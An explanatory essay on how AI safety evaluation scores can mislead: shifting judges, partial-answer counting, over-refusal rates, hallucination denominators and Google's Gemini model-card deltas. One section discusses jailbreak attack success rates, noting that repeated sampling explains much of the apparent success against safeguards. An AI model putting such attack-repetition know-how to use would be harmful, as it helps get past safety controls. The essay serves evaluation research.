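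By then, GPT-5.2 Instant was scoring 99.5% on mental health, which left almost no room to measure further progress. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations. The tests appeared the following month in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which cites saturation of the earlier tests as one reason for the new ones. An AI model now plays the user and reacts to each response, so two models taking the test no longer face the same conversation.

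OpenAI also switched from scoring only the model's final response to reporting the share of all its responses that comply with policy. If a model gives ten responses in each of 100 conversations and only the last response in each breaks policy, it scores 0% by the old method and 90% by the new one. The simulated users may well make the test harder, which would lower scores. GPT-5.1 Instant's mental health score was 88.3% on the old test and 83.2% on the new one, but the difference doesn't show how much each change contributed.

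GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.5, depends on whether it is compared with GPT-5.5's original or revised scores. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% on both mental health and emotional reliance. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.1% and 95.3%. That is 1 point higher on mental health and 2.8 points lower on emotional reliance than GPT-5.5's April scores, but 17.1 and 3.8 points higher than the scores listed for GPT-5.5 in July.

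OpenAI explains that scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and "may vary slightly" from those published before, but GPT-5.5's score fell by 16.1 points, which is more than a slight change. GPT-5.5 may have become worse at these conversations after its release, or OpenAI may have changed the test. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking are identical in the two cards to a tenth of a point, which suggests that OpenAI copied them without running the tests again. If the test did change, the July table mixes results from two versions.

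The same table contains a more likely example of a reclassification artifact in another category. OpenAI said it had merged "harassment" into "hate" to remove overlaps. In April, GPT-5.1 Thinking had scored 70.6% on harassment and 80.8% on hate, so a merged score should fall between the two, but the July table still lists 80.8%. GPT-5.5 had scored 82.2% and 86.8%, but its July score was 100%. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.5's hate score was low because of requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. No longer counting those translations as failures probably explains part of the rise. If OpenAI didn't also correct the older models' scores, the newer models appear to have improved more than they did.

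Which Instant model looks safer on self-harm depends on the card. GPT-5.3 Instant scored higher than GPT-5.5 Instant in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, but lower in the August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1%, slightly below GPT-5.5 Instant's May score but 6.2 points above GPT-5.5 Instant's August score. In the August card, OpenAI warned readers not to compare scores across cards, because policies, judges and test cases change over time.

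OpenAI reported some other results only as percentage improvements, without the scores themselves. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases where the warning signs were spread across several conversations. A score can't exceed 100%, so the starting score must have been 72% or lower. The model's system card, published ten days earlier, listed a self-harm score of 91.3%. Both figures could be accurate because the tests cover different situations, but a reader who saw only the system card would have missed a considerable weakness.

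### When tests and live traffic disagree

Scores on difficult cases don't always move in the same direction as behaviour in ordinary use. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October model on the mental health test but slightly better in an early trial with real users, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the trial result. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the previous default model on the self-harm test, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesired responses in live trials.

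The live trials are weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because failures are so rare that a small trial could easily miss an increase. The tests focus on conversations where a bad response could do the most harm, so worse results on them could matter even if the overall failure rate barely changes.

The latest of these cards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), keeps the tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three, and repeats its warning about comparing scores across cards.

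## Refusals: how partial answers are counted

OpenAI changed how its models handle risky requests in general when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, two months before it published its mental health taxonomy. It had trained earlier models to either answer a request in full or refuse it. It trained GPT-5 to give as much help as the safety policy allows, an approach called "safe completion". A model trained this way gives more partial answers, and it isn't obvious how a simple refusal rate should count them.

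### Why OpenAI stopped training for refusals

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* uses a technical question about igniting fireworks to explain the problem. The person asking could be preparing a display or building a bomb, and the wording doesn't reveal which. o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, answered in full, with figures, but refused outright when the researchers asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist.

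*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in two stages. The model first learns from sample responses of three kinds: a full answer to a harmless request, general guidance when the policy restricts the details, and a polite refusal with alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe. It then produces its own responses, and the reward for each is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1.

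Suppose a curt refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A full answer with some risky detail might score 0.3 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.3. A careful partial answer that scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness gets the highest reward of the three, 0.6. A severe violation scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, a model had to refuse if a prompt sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the response would give "meaningful facilitation", which means making a harmful act materially easier. A model may now describe well-known car theft methods in broad terms but can't give usable steps. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model must refuse to give even this overview.

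### An old metric under a new policy

OpenAI was already scoring outputs before it introduced safe completions. Its *Safety evaluations hub*, a page of test results last updated in May 2025, lists "not_unsafe", the policy-based metric that OpenAI later used for the mental health tests. The hub also defines "not_overrefuse", which checks whether the model complied with a harmless request.

The name "not_unsafe" therefore stayed the same while the policy behind it changed. A judge applying the old policy strictly could have failed a general overview of car theft that passes under the new one. By September 2026 OpenAI was calling its main metric the "safe completion rate", which also covers the actions a model takes.

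Yuan and colleagues compare the old and new models only under the new policy. They don't report how often either model refused, or how either would have scored under the old policy. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each, GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was 9 points higher than o3's when the intent was unclear and 10 points higher when it was malicious.

Those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in this training. In this pair, safe completion improved safety on prompts with unclear intent. Safety changed little on the other prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. The average helpfulness of safe responses to malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale.

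The best evidence that the new policy didn't create the gains is that reviewers who never saw it also found gains. They used their own judgment to rate responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, and rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's. For the smaller pair of models, the figures were 90% for safe completion and 87% for refusal training. Reviewers also found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. The safety gain is about half as large as the one measured by the automated judge, though the reviewers saw a narrower range of topics.

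The new model's failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a judge that hadn't seen the policy rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe responses overall, so it must have given fewer moderately or highly harmful ones, rather than just diluting the same number with mild failures.

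### Two thousand prompts

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Refused | Partly answered | Fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 40 | 80 | 880 |

The refusal rate on harmful prompts is 70%. If a judge reads the 200 partial answers and finds 150 harmless, the safe-response rate is 85%. On harmless prompts, the over-refusal rate (the share the model wrongly declines) is 4% if testers count only plain refusals and 12% if they also count partial answers.

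A team could therefore take the same 2,000 responses and report that safety rose from 70% to 85% while over-refusal fell from 12% to 4%, just by switching from the refusal rate to the safe-response rate and no longer counting partial answers as over-refusals.

People usually read the scores on harmful and harmless prompts together because an easy way to improve one can make the other worse. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful prompts and terribly on harmless ones. When both scores improve, readers reasonably assume that the model has become better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Relabelling can create the same impression, depending on how the testers count partial answers in each set.

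| Treatment of partial answers | Safety score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in both sets | 70% | 4% |
| Refusals in both sets | 90% | 12% |
| Failures in both sets | 70% | 12% |
| Safe if harmless, and never over-refusals | 85% | 4% |

When testers reclassify partial answers from "answers" to "refusals", the safety score improves and over-refusal worsens, which is the familiar trade-off. Both scores improve only when testers switch, on both measures, from counting partial answers against the model to counting them in its favor.

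The pooled rate also rises. The model handles 1,580 of the 2,000 prompts well (79%) under the harshest reading and 1,810 (90.5%) under the last rule in the table.

A helpfulness score can rise at the same time. Yuan and colleagues average helpfulness over safe responses only, so that a model gets no credit for useful bomb-making instructions. On their scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and a partial answer scores 3. If the judge treats every partial answer to a harmful prompt as unsafe, the 700 refusals are the only safe responses and their average is 1. If the judge instead accepts 150 partial answers as safe, the average rises to about 1.35.

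The last rule in the table is probably the best of the four for harmful prompts. An overview that gives no dangerous detail isn't a safety failure, but a refusal rate counts it as one. For harmless prompts, the rule is too lenient if the partial answers leave out what the user needed.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in the trade-off between handling harmful requests safely and helping with legitimate ones. It compared the models on one chart, which is much better evidence than two figures from different years because the same rule for counting partial answers applies to every model. That rule can still favour whichever model gives more partial answers.

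The new measures also can't distinguish better safe responses from worse ones, because they record only whether a response is unsafe. *When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they have been feeling hopeless. A brief expression of sympathy and a crisis line number would pass a typical safety test. So would asking what has been happening and listening to the answer, as a good therapist might. OpenAI's separate helpfulness score therefore matters more now than it did when a safe response usually meant a refusal.

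### Where researchers put partial answers

Research teams have no common rule for counting partial answers. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to different kinds of refusal, groups "partial compliance" with refusals. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, groups it with compliance.

These rules sound like opposites because the two studies use the term for different things. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, it means general information that nobody could act on. In *SomaliBench Eval*, a refusal followed by general principles counts as compliance only if the principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. The two studies would probably agree about many individual responses, though this isn't clear from the labels alone.

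The judge in *SomaliBench Eval*, an AI model with its own safety training, refused to classify 34 of the 800 responses. The researchers labelled those by hand and kept them in the count, which was wise, since a judge is more likely to refuse to classify alarming material.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) shows how much the way partial answers are counted can affect a finding. It tested how language models respond to political requests in Chinese and English. Models developed in China openly refused requests about China 18.4 percentage points more often than comparable requests about other places. The gap grew to 32.3 points when partial answers were also counted as not helping.

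The recoding had such a large effect because the partial answers were concentrated in Chinese, where they made up 22% of political answers, compared with 2.2% in English. The Chinese partial answers were also disproportionately responses to requests about China. The same recoding left the English results unchanged and barely affected a separate finding, a gap of about 30 points on requests related to collective action. The main result used the narrower definition, so it understated how often the models withheld help.

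Testers can avoid much of the problem by reporting partial answers separately. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase their refusals, found that models complied fully with 17% of harmful requests and partially with 4%. Readers can use the 17% figure or add the two to get 21%, depending on their purpose.

Separate reporting works only if judges can recognize a partial answer, and they often can't. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), human annotators agreed on only 48.57% of partial refusals, and automated classification identified 41.67% of them. Partial refusals were easily confused with compliance. A judge that identified 41.67% of the 200 partial answers in the example would find about 83. If it classed the other 117 as full answers, it would report 217 full answers to harmful prompts instead of 100.

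### When attack success rates can be compared

Safety testers also measure how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge decides the attempt worked. Companies use it to argue that a new model is safer than an old one, and researchers use it to argue that one attack method is stronger than another.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. They set out two conditions that together justify a comparison. Conceptual coherence requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. Measurement validity requires each rate to measure its quantity well.

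Chouldechova and colleagues explain the first condition with a medical example. If researchers compared three-year survival under a standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one, the new treatment could look better because its patients had less time to die. Adding more patients wouldn't fix that. No competent medical journal would accept this comparison, but they found an equivalent in published AI research.

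In that study, one attack method had a success rate of 89% and a rival had 31%. The first method generated 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, whereas the second generated only one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed about 98% of the time. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the difference between them doesn't establish which method is stronger.

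Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no attack method, to an older Llama model 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more varied. They counted a request as a success if any response complied, and the success rate was 83%. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, the best one had reached 88% on the same model. The comparison is rough because the judges weren't identical, but much of the success credited to sophisticated attacks seems to come from repeated attempts.

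The second condition is that the prompts match what the test is supposed to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that the earlier study had classified as violating OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would be a clear violation for one prompt, borderline for seven and clearly acceptable for two. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something, rather than asking it to do so. Answering an acceptable prompt counts against a model if the prompt is in the harmful set. If testers moved that prompt to the harmless set, the same answer would count in the model's favour.

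### How judge errors create a gap

The judge also has to be about equally reliable on each system, and in the same way. Suppose a is the true share of harmful responses. The judge correctly flags a proportion t of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a proportion f of the harmless ones. On average, the measured rate will be:

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Two systems with the same true rate can therefore get different scores if t or f differs between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures determine the judge's errors, shown here for 1,000 responses from each system.

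| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful responses the judge flags | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless responses the judge flags | 80 | 150 |
| Total flagged | 460 (46%) | 600 (60%) |
| Correct verdicts | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

The judge misses more harm from system A and raises more false alarms about system B. These errors create a 14-point gap between two equally safe systems, so reporting that the judge is "80% accurate on both" would give readers false confidence.

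If testers know both error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

a = (measured rate − f)/(t − f)

This gives (46 − 16)/(76 − 16) = 50% for system A and (60 − 30)/(90 − 30) = 50% for system B. To estimate t and f, testers need people to label a sample of each system's responses. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance this way and note that studies of attacks rarely do.

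They also cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an AI judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The same research found that judges often mistook an earlier Claude model's unusual way of responding safely for harmful behaviour.

Moving from refusals to safe completions is likely to cause this kind of uneven error. Plain refusals are easy to recognize, but even human annotators disagree about partial answers. A judge could therefore be very accurate on o3's refusals and much less accurate on GPT-5's partial answers. False alarms would make GPT-5 look less safe than it is, and missed harm would make it look safer. The human reviews in OpenAI's study give some reassurance that GPT-5 was safer, but they don't establish how much safer.

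### Twelve judges for the same responses

Pathologists took years to drift towards higher scores for the same slides, but a testing team can change an AI judge in an afternoon by rewording its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of such rewording. Zhang collected six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, then had one judge model classify them under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm.

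For DeepSeek V3, the share of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A developer that switched from the strictest version to the most lenient could have reported a drop of nearly two thirds in its model's harmful responses. For GPT-4.1, the range was only 3.2% to 5.2%.

Some of the versions differed in approach. For example, half had the judge examine a response claim by claim, and half had it give a single overall verdict. But among versions with the same approach, rewording alone changed DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points. In each group of three, the third wording usually gave the highest rates, although Zhang had meant all three to be equivalent.

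The models' rankings were more stable than their scores. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 versions, but models with similar scores did change places. GLM-5 scored 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.8% under one version, compared with 15.0% and 16.8% under another. A large difference between two models under one judge is therefore fairly good evidence of a real difference, but a change in one model's score between two judges may be very weak evidence.

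Most of the disagreement seems to come from copyright, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points. The range was 5.4 points or less in every other category, and zero for harassment. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so their variation alone could move an overall score by about 10 points. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of protected text is harmful. Partial answers present much the same difficulty. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so the study can't show which wording is most accurate.

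Other studies found much smaller effects. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how well models understand physical risks, rescored five models' responses with two other judges, and no score moved by more than 1.5 points. The judges had reference answers and fixed criteria. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts about answers to cybersecurity tests. Some of the tasks were true-or-false questions, which leave a judge little to interpret.

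Disagreement was greater when judges had to decide whether a response was appropriate. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that the choice of judge could change a model's rate of appropriate responses by about 20 points. For *VEILED-SH* (2026), three judges used written reference policies to score the same responses to prompts with indirect signs of self-harm. The share of fully acceptable responses still differed between judges by up to 7.8 points, depending on the system and the type of user. Automated judges that agree closely may still make the same mistakes, so agreement between them can't replace a check against human ratings.

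### Two denominators for hallucination

Tests of factual knowledge have a similar problem with questions that a model declines to answer. In the document that introduced its new mental health scores, OpenAI reported that the October 2025 version of its default model had an accuracy of 44% and a "hallucination rate" of 52% on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. The model presumably didn't try to answer the remaining 4%.

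| Questions counted | Share answered wrongly |
|---|---|
| All questions | 52% |
| Questions the model attempted | 54% |
| Questions the model didn't answer correctly | 93% |

The last figure is 52 divided by 56. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses this denominator for the hallucination rate on its test, AA-Omniscience. Someone comparing its figures with OpenAI's could conclude that one model invents answers far more often than another, even if the two behave alike.

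OpenAI doesn't state its denominator, but its numbers rule out some possibilities. It describes SimpleQA as measuring accuracy "for attempted answers". If both rates covered only attempted answers, and every attempt was either right or wrong, they would add up to 100%. They add up to 96%, so at least one must cover all the questions. The table assumes that both do, which is the simplest reading. The 93% would become 88% if only the accuracy rate were limited to attempted answers, and 85% if only the hallucination rate were.

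Models can also rank differently under the two denominators. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly, gets 15% wrong and declines 5%, while another answers 40% correctly, gets 30% wrong and declines 30%. The first model has the lower error rate among all questions (15% versus 30%) but the higher rate among questions not answered correctly (75% versus 50%).

Someone choosing a model for looking things up would probably care more about the first comparison, because the second model gives twice as many wrong answers. The second comparison would matter more to someone studying whether models admit ignorance, because the first model guesses on three quarters of the questions it can't answer correctly. A developer that switched between the two definitions could report a fall from 93% to 52% without any change in the model's answers.

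## Google's Gemini model cards: evaluations revised between releases

OpenAI lists a score for each model, so readers could see that GPT-5.5's mental health score dropped 16 points between April and July. Such a shift is much harder to spot in Google's Gemini model cards, because Google publishes only the difference between a new model and a named earlier one.

For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) compares the model's violation rate with that of Gemini 3 Pro. The violation rate is the share of responses that an automated judge flags for breaking Google's content policies, which cover areas such as hate speech, dangerous instructions and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The card lists a change of +0.10% for text-to-text safety, marked "non-egregious", and −0.33% for image-to-text safety, which covers written responses to images. This means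 3.1 Pro did very slightly worse on text and slightly better on images.

Google doesn't publish the rates themselves, so a rise of 0.10 could take a model from 1% to 1.1% or from 30% to 30.1%. A large fall sets a minimum for the earlier model's rate. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), the image figure is −21.7, so the judge must have flagged at least 21.7% of the responses from the comparison model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Readers could not have inferred this from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025), which showed that model doing better on images than its predecessor. The test prompts are probably much harder than ordinary requests, so the rate in everyday use would be lower.

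### Which direction is better

Google describes each figure as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease", meaning percentage points, which is easy to misread as a relative change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) lists a rise of 4.1 points on text for a preview version of the model. OECD's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reported this as "4.1% more unsafe text". A 4.1-point rise would mean 82% more unsafe responses if the rate started at 5%, and about 21% more if it started at 20%.

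Google DeepMind's cards for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, starting with the *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), explain that a decrease means fewer violations. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) dropped that explanation and relied on colours, as did the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) a month later. The main text of *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives the colours as blue and orange, but a footnote gives them as green and yellow. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) added "Lower is better" beside each safety figure, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) kept it.

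Google also changed what one row measured, so that a rise became bad instead of good. The row measured instruction following until July 2025. In November Google replaced this with unjustified refusals, but wrote in a footnote that the types of evaluation had stayed the same.

The table below covers 13 cards. Two of them, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) from April and the updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) from May, are for the same model. Changes are in percentage points, and a minus sign means fewer violations.

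| Model (date of card) | Compared with | Text | Other languages | Images | Unit and direction as printed | Warning about earlier cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash (April 2025) | 1.5 Pro | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.5 | %, explained in words | None |
| 2.5 Pro, March version (April 2025) | 1.5 Pro | −3.6 | −2.1 | −4.2 | %, explained in words | None |
| 2.5 Pro, March version (May 2025) | 1.5 Pro | −7.0 | −2.14 | −0.8 | %, explained in words | "Not directly comparable" |
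| 2.5 Pro, May version (May 2025) | 1.5 Pro | −8.6 | −1.87 | −2.8 | %, explained in words | Same |
| 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | %, explained in words | Same |
| 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking mode (July 2025) | 2.0 Flash-Lite | +3.7 | +1.1 | −5.6 | %, explained in words | Same |
| 3 Pro (November 2025) | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | %, colours only | Same |
| 3 Flash (December 2025) | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | %, colours only | Same |
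| 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | %, colours only | Same |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026) | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 | %, colours only | Same |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | %, colours only | Same |
| 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | Percentage points, "Lower is better" | Same |
| 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | pp, "Lower is better" | Same |
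| 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | pp, "Lower is better" | Same |

Google's summaries don't always describe these figures accurately. In the 3.1 Pro model card, Google writes that the model "outperforms" 3 Pro across safety and tone, but two of the three violation rates rose and tone improved by only 0.02 points. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the release, more accurately calls the numbers "a wash". In July 2026 Google cited multilingual safety as an area where 3.6 Flash outperformed its predecessor, with violations down 5.45 points. When the same measure rose by 5.4 points in September, Google wrote that it had "regressed slightly".

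### One pair of models, two sets of results

In both the April and the May card, Google compared the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to a footnote in the May card, only the newer model's name had changed. But on the revised tests, its advantage on text nearly doubled, from 3.6 to 7.0 points, while its advantage on images fell from 4.2 to 0.8 and its advantage in instruction following fell from 12.6 to 4.3. Chance variation between runs may explain some of this, but shifts this large are more likely due to the revision. The figures for tone and other languages hardly changed, perhaps because Google hadn't revised those tests.

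This is the closest thing in the cards to double scoring, and it gives some idea of how much a revision can matter. The text and image figures each moved by 3.4 points, and only one text change in the seven cards from December 2025 onwards was larger.

The revision could also have misled anyone comparing the two versions of 2.5 Pro on images. On the revised test, the March version was 0.8 points better than 1.5 Pro and the May version was 2.8 points better, an improvement of 2 points. But the April card, which used the earlier test, listed the March version as 4.2 points better than 1.5 Pro, so the May version looks worse if the two cards' figures are compared directly.

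Comparisons within a card can still be sound if Google runs both models on the same prompts with the same judge, because harder prompts or a stricter rule then apply to both. The new figures for an unchanged pair of models suggest that Google did rerun both in May. Even so, the revised judge could make more mistakes about one model than the other.

The June card for 2.5 Flash is less clear. For the preview version, it lists rises of 4.1 points on text and 9.6 on images, the same figures the OECD entry quoted that spring. For the final version, it lists rises of 8.7 and 12.9 points. If Google copied the preview's figures from an earlier card and had since revised the tests, part of the apparent decline between the two versions could be an artifact of the revision.

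### Why the changes don't add up

Adding up the changes reported in each model card can give the wrong answer about whether Gemini has become safer over several releases, even if every card is correct.

Suppose a developer releases three models, A, B and C. Its original test has 800 direct requests for harmful material and 200 requests framed as fiction. Before releasing C, the developer decides that the test is unbalanced and changes it to 500 of each.

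| Violation rate | Direct requests | Fictional requests | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 17.5% |
| Model B | 4% | 24% | 8% | 14% |
| Model C | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12.5% |

B's card reports a violation rate 2 points lower than A's on the original test, and C's card reports a rate 1.5 points lower than B's on the revised test. These changes add up to a drop of 3.5 points. But C's rate is actually 1 point higher than A's on the original test and 5 points lower on the revised test, so the sum doesn't match the difference between A and C on either test.

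C handles fiction better than A but direct requests worse, so which model is safer depends on how much each kind of request matters. The cards don't show this difference because they report only one combined figure, and the mix of requests behind it changes between releases.

Adding the changes would give the right total if the gap between B and C were the same on both tests. The revised test could be much harder, as long as it raised both models' rates by the same number of points. In the example, C is 3 points worse than B on the original test and 1.5 points better on the revised one, so the sum is off by 4.5 points.

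For the main Flash models, the text changes from 2.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash add up to +1.1 points, which would make 3.8 Flash slightly worse than 2.0 Flash. But a single revision moved the 2.5 Pro comparison by 3.4 points, and this sum combines six comparisons, so even its direction is unreliable. The image changes add up to a more worrying +10.6 points, mostly from the first card, and the last four are all zero. Without the rates, readers can't tell whether those last four models had almost no violations left or kept failing equally often. Google could answer both questions by running 2.0 Flash and 3.8 Flash on the same test.

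### Why Google revises its tests

Google says it revises its evaluations to reduce its automated judge's false positives (harmless responses flagged as violations) and false negatives (missed violations), and updates the prompts to keep them balanced and of high quality. These are good reasons, since freezing the test would keep its known mistakes. Fewer false positives lower the reported violation rate and fewer false negatives raise it, but both make the rate more accurate.

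Google was also right to disclose the problem. The two April 2025 cards have no warning, so a reader could reasonably have compared their figures with those in later cards. Since May 2025, Google has told readers not to make such comparisons.

The warning would be more useful if it named the tests Google changed, but Google repeats it almost word for word in every card. It appears in the cards for both 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, which came out less than three weeks apart, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index. Google may have revised its tests in that time or just reused the text. It evidently reuses some text, because a footnote in the 3.8 Flash card names Gemini 3 Flash as the comparison model for tone, while the table uses 3.7 Flash.

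Google could list which tests changed and publish the previous pair's results on the new version, as it did in May 2025. Keeping a fixed set of prompts in every version would also help.

### A second look at flagged responses

Google's staff look for "egregious or dangerous material" in the responses that the automated judge flags. Since June 2025, Google has reported in the cards that "losses were overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. It doesn't define "losses" or "egregious", and it gives no counts.

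False positives and mild violations are very different findings, because a mild violation is still a violation. Suppose an old and a new model each give 1,000 responses, and the judge flags 50 from the old model and 80 from the new one. The review could find either of these results for the new model:

| Flagged responses | Old model | New model, first case | New model, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
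| False positives | 20 | 48 | 20 |
| Mild violations | 29 | 31 | 56 |
| Grave violations | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 80 | 80 |

In the first case, the new model is hardly worse than the old one, with 32 real violations instead of 30. In the second, real violations have doubled and grave ones have quadrupled. Google could truthfully publish the same +3-point change and the same sentence about the review in both cases, because at least 95% of the flagged responses are false positives or mild. Readers could tell which case applied if Google published a count by severity for both models. The line between mild and grave would have to stay fixed, or stage migration could distort those counts too.

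Google gave more detail in its mid-2025 cards for 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite, writing that the genuine losses mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often for creative work such as historical fiction. It had also trained these models to answer prompts that earlier ones might have wrongly refused. The rise in violations may therefore be partly a real effect of refusing less, and not only a measurement problem. The Gemini 3 cards keep the general statement about the review but omit this breakdown.

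Separate testing gives some support to Google's account of 2.5 Flash. Evaluators outside the development team, using prompts kept from the developers, found the model's safety similar to that of 2.0 Flash. Google published no figures from those tests either, so readers can't tell how similar the two models were.

Reviewing only flagged responses makes a model look safer than it is, because the reviewers can find false positives but not false negatives. In the first case above, they would cut the number of violations from 80 to 32. If the judge had also missed 40 violations among the 920 responses it didn't flag, the true number would be 72, much closer to the judge's 80 than to the reviewers' 32. Missed violations can be common, as they were in MLCommons's trial benchmark. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged responses would show roughly how many the judge missed.

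Another bias arises if staff review only the tests on which a new model did worse. Suppose two models are equally safe, but false positives happen to make the new one look 3 points worse on text and 3 points better on images. The reviewers examine the text result and attribute it to false positives. Nobody examines the image result, so it still counts as an improvement.

Google doesn't specify whether it reviews apparent improvements as carefully as regressions. In its tables, it labeled most rises "non-egregious" until May 2026 but never added a qualifier to a fall. It left the published figures uncorrected, so the review affects how readers interpret a rise but not its size. Falls deserve the same scrutiny. 3.1 Pro's 0.33-point improvement on images could come entirely from fewer false positives, and a large drop in mild violations could hide a small increase in serious ones.

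## METR: re-estimating how long tasks take

Google's cards sort test prompts by type of content, while tests of what an AI agent can do often sort tasks into difficulty bins. Testers treat the tasks in a bin as equally hard, often because they take a person about the same time. That time is an estimate, and a new estimate can move a task into another bin.

Suppose a model solves 90% of 100 short tasks and 30% of 50 long ones. The testers then decide that 20 of the short tasks take people longer than first estimated, and relabel them as long. The model had solved 12 of those 20, or 60%.

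| | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 90 of 100 solved (90%) | 78 of 80 solved (97.5%) |
| Long tasks | 15 of 50 solved (30%) | 27 of 70 solved (38.6%) |
| All tasks | 105 of 150 solved (70%) | 105 of 150 solved (70%) |

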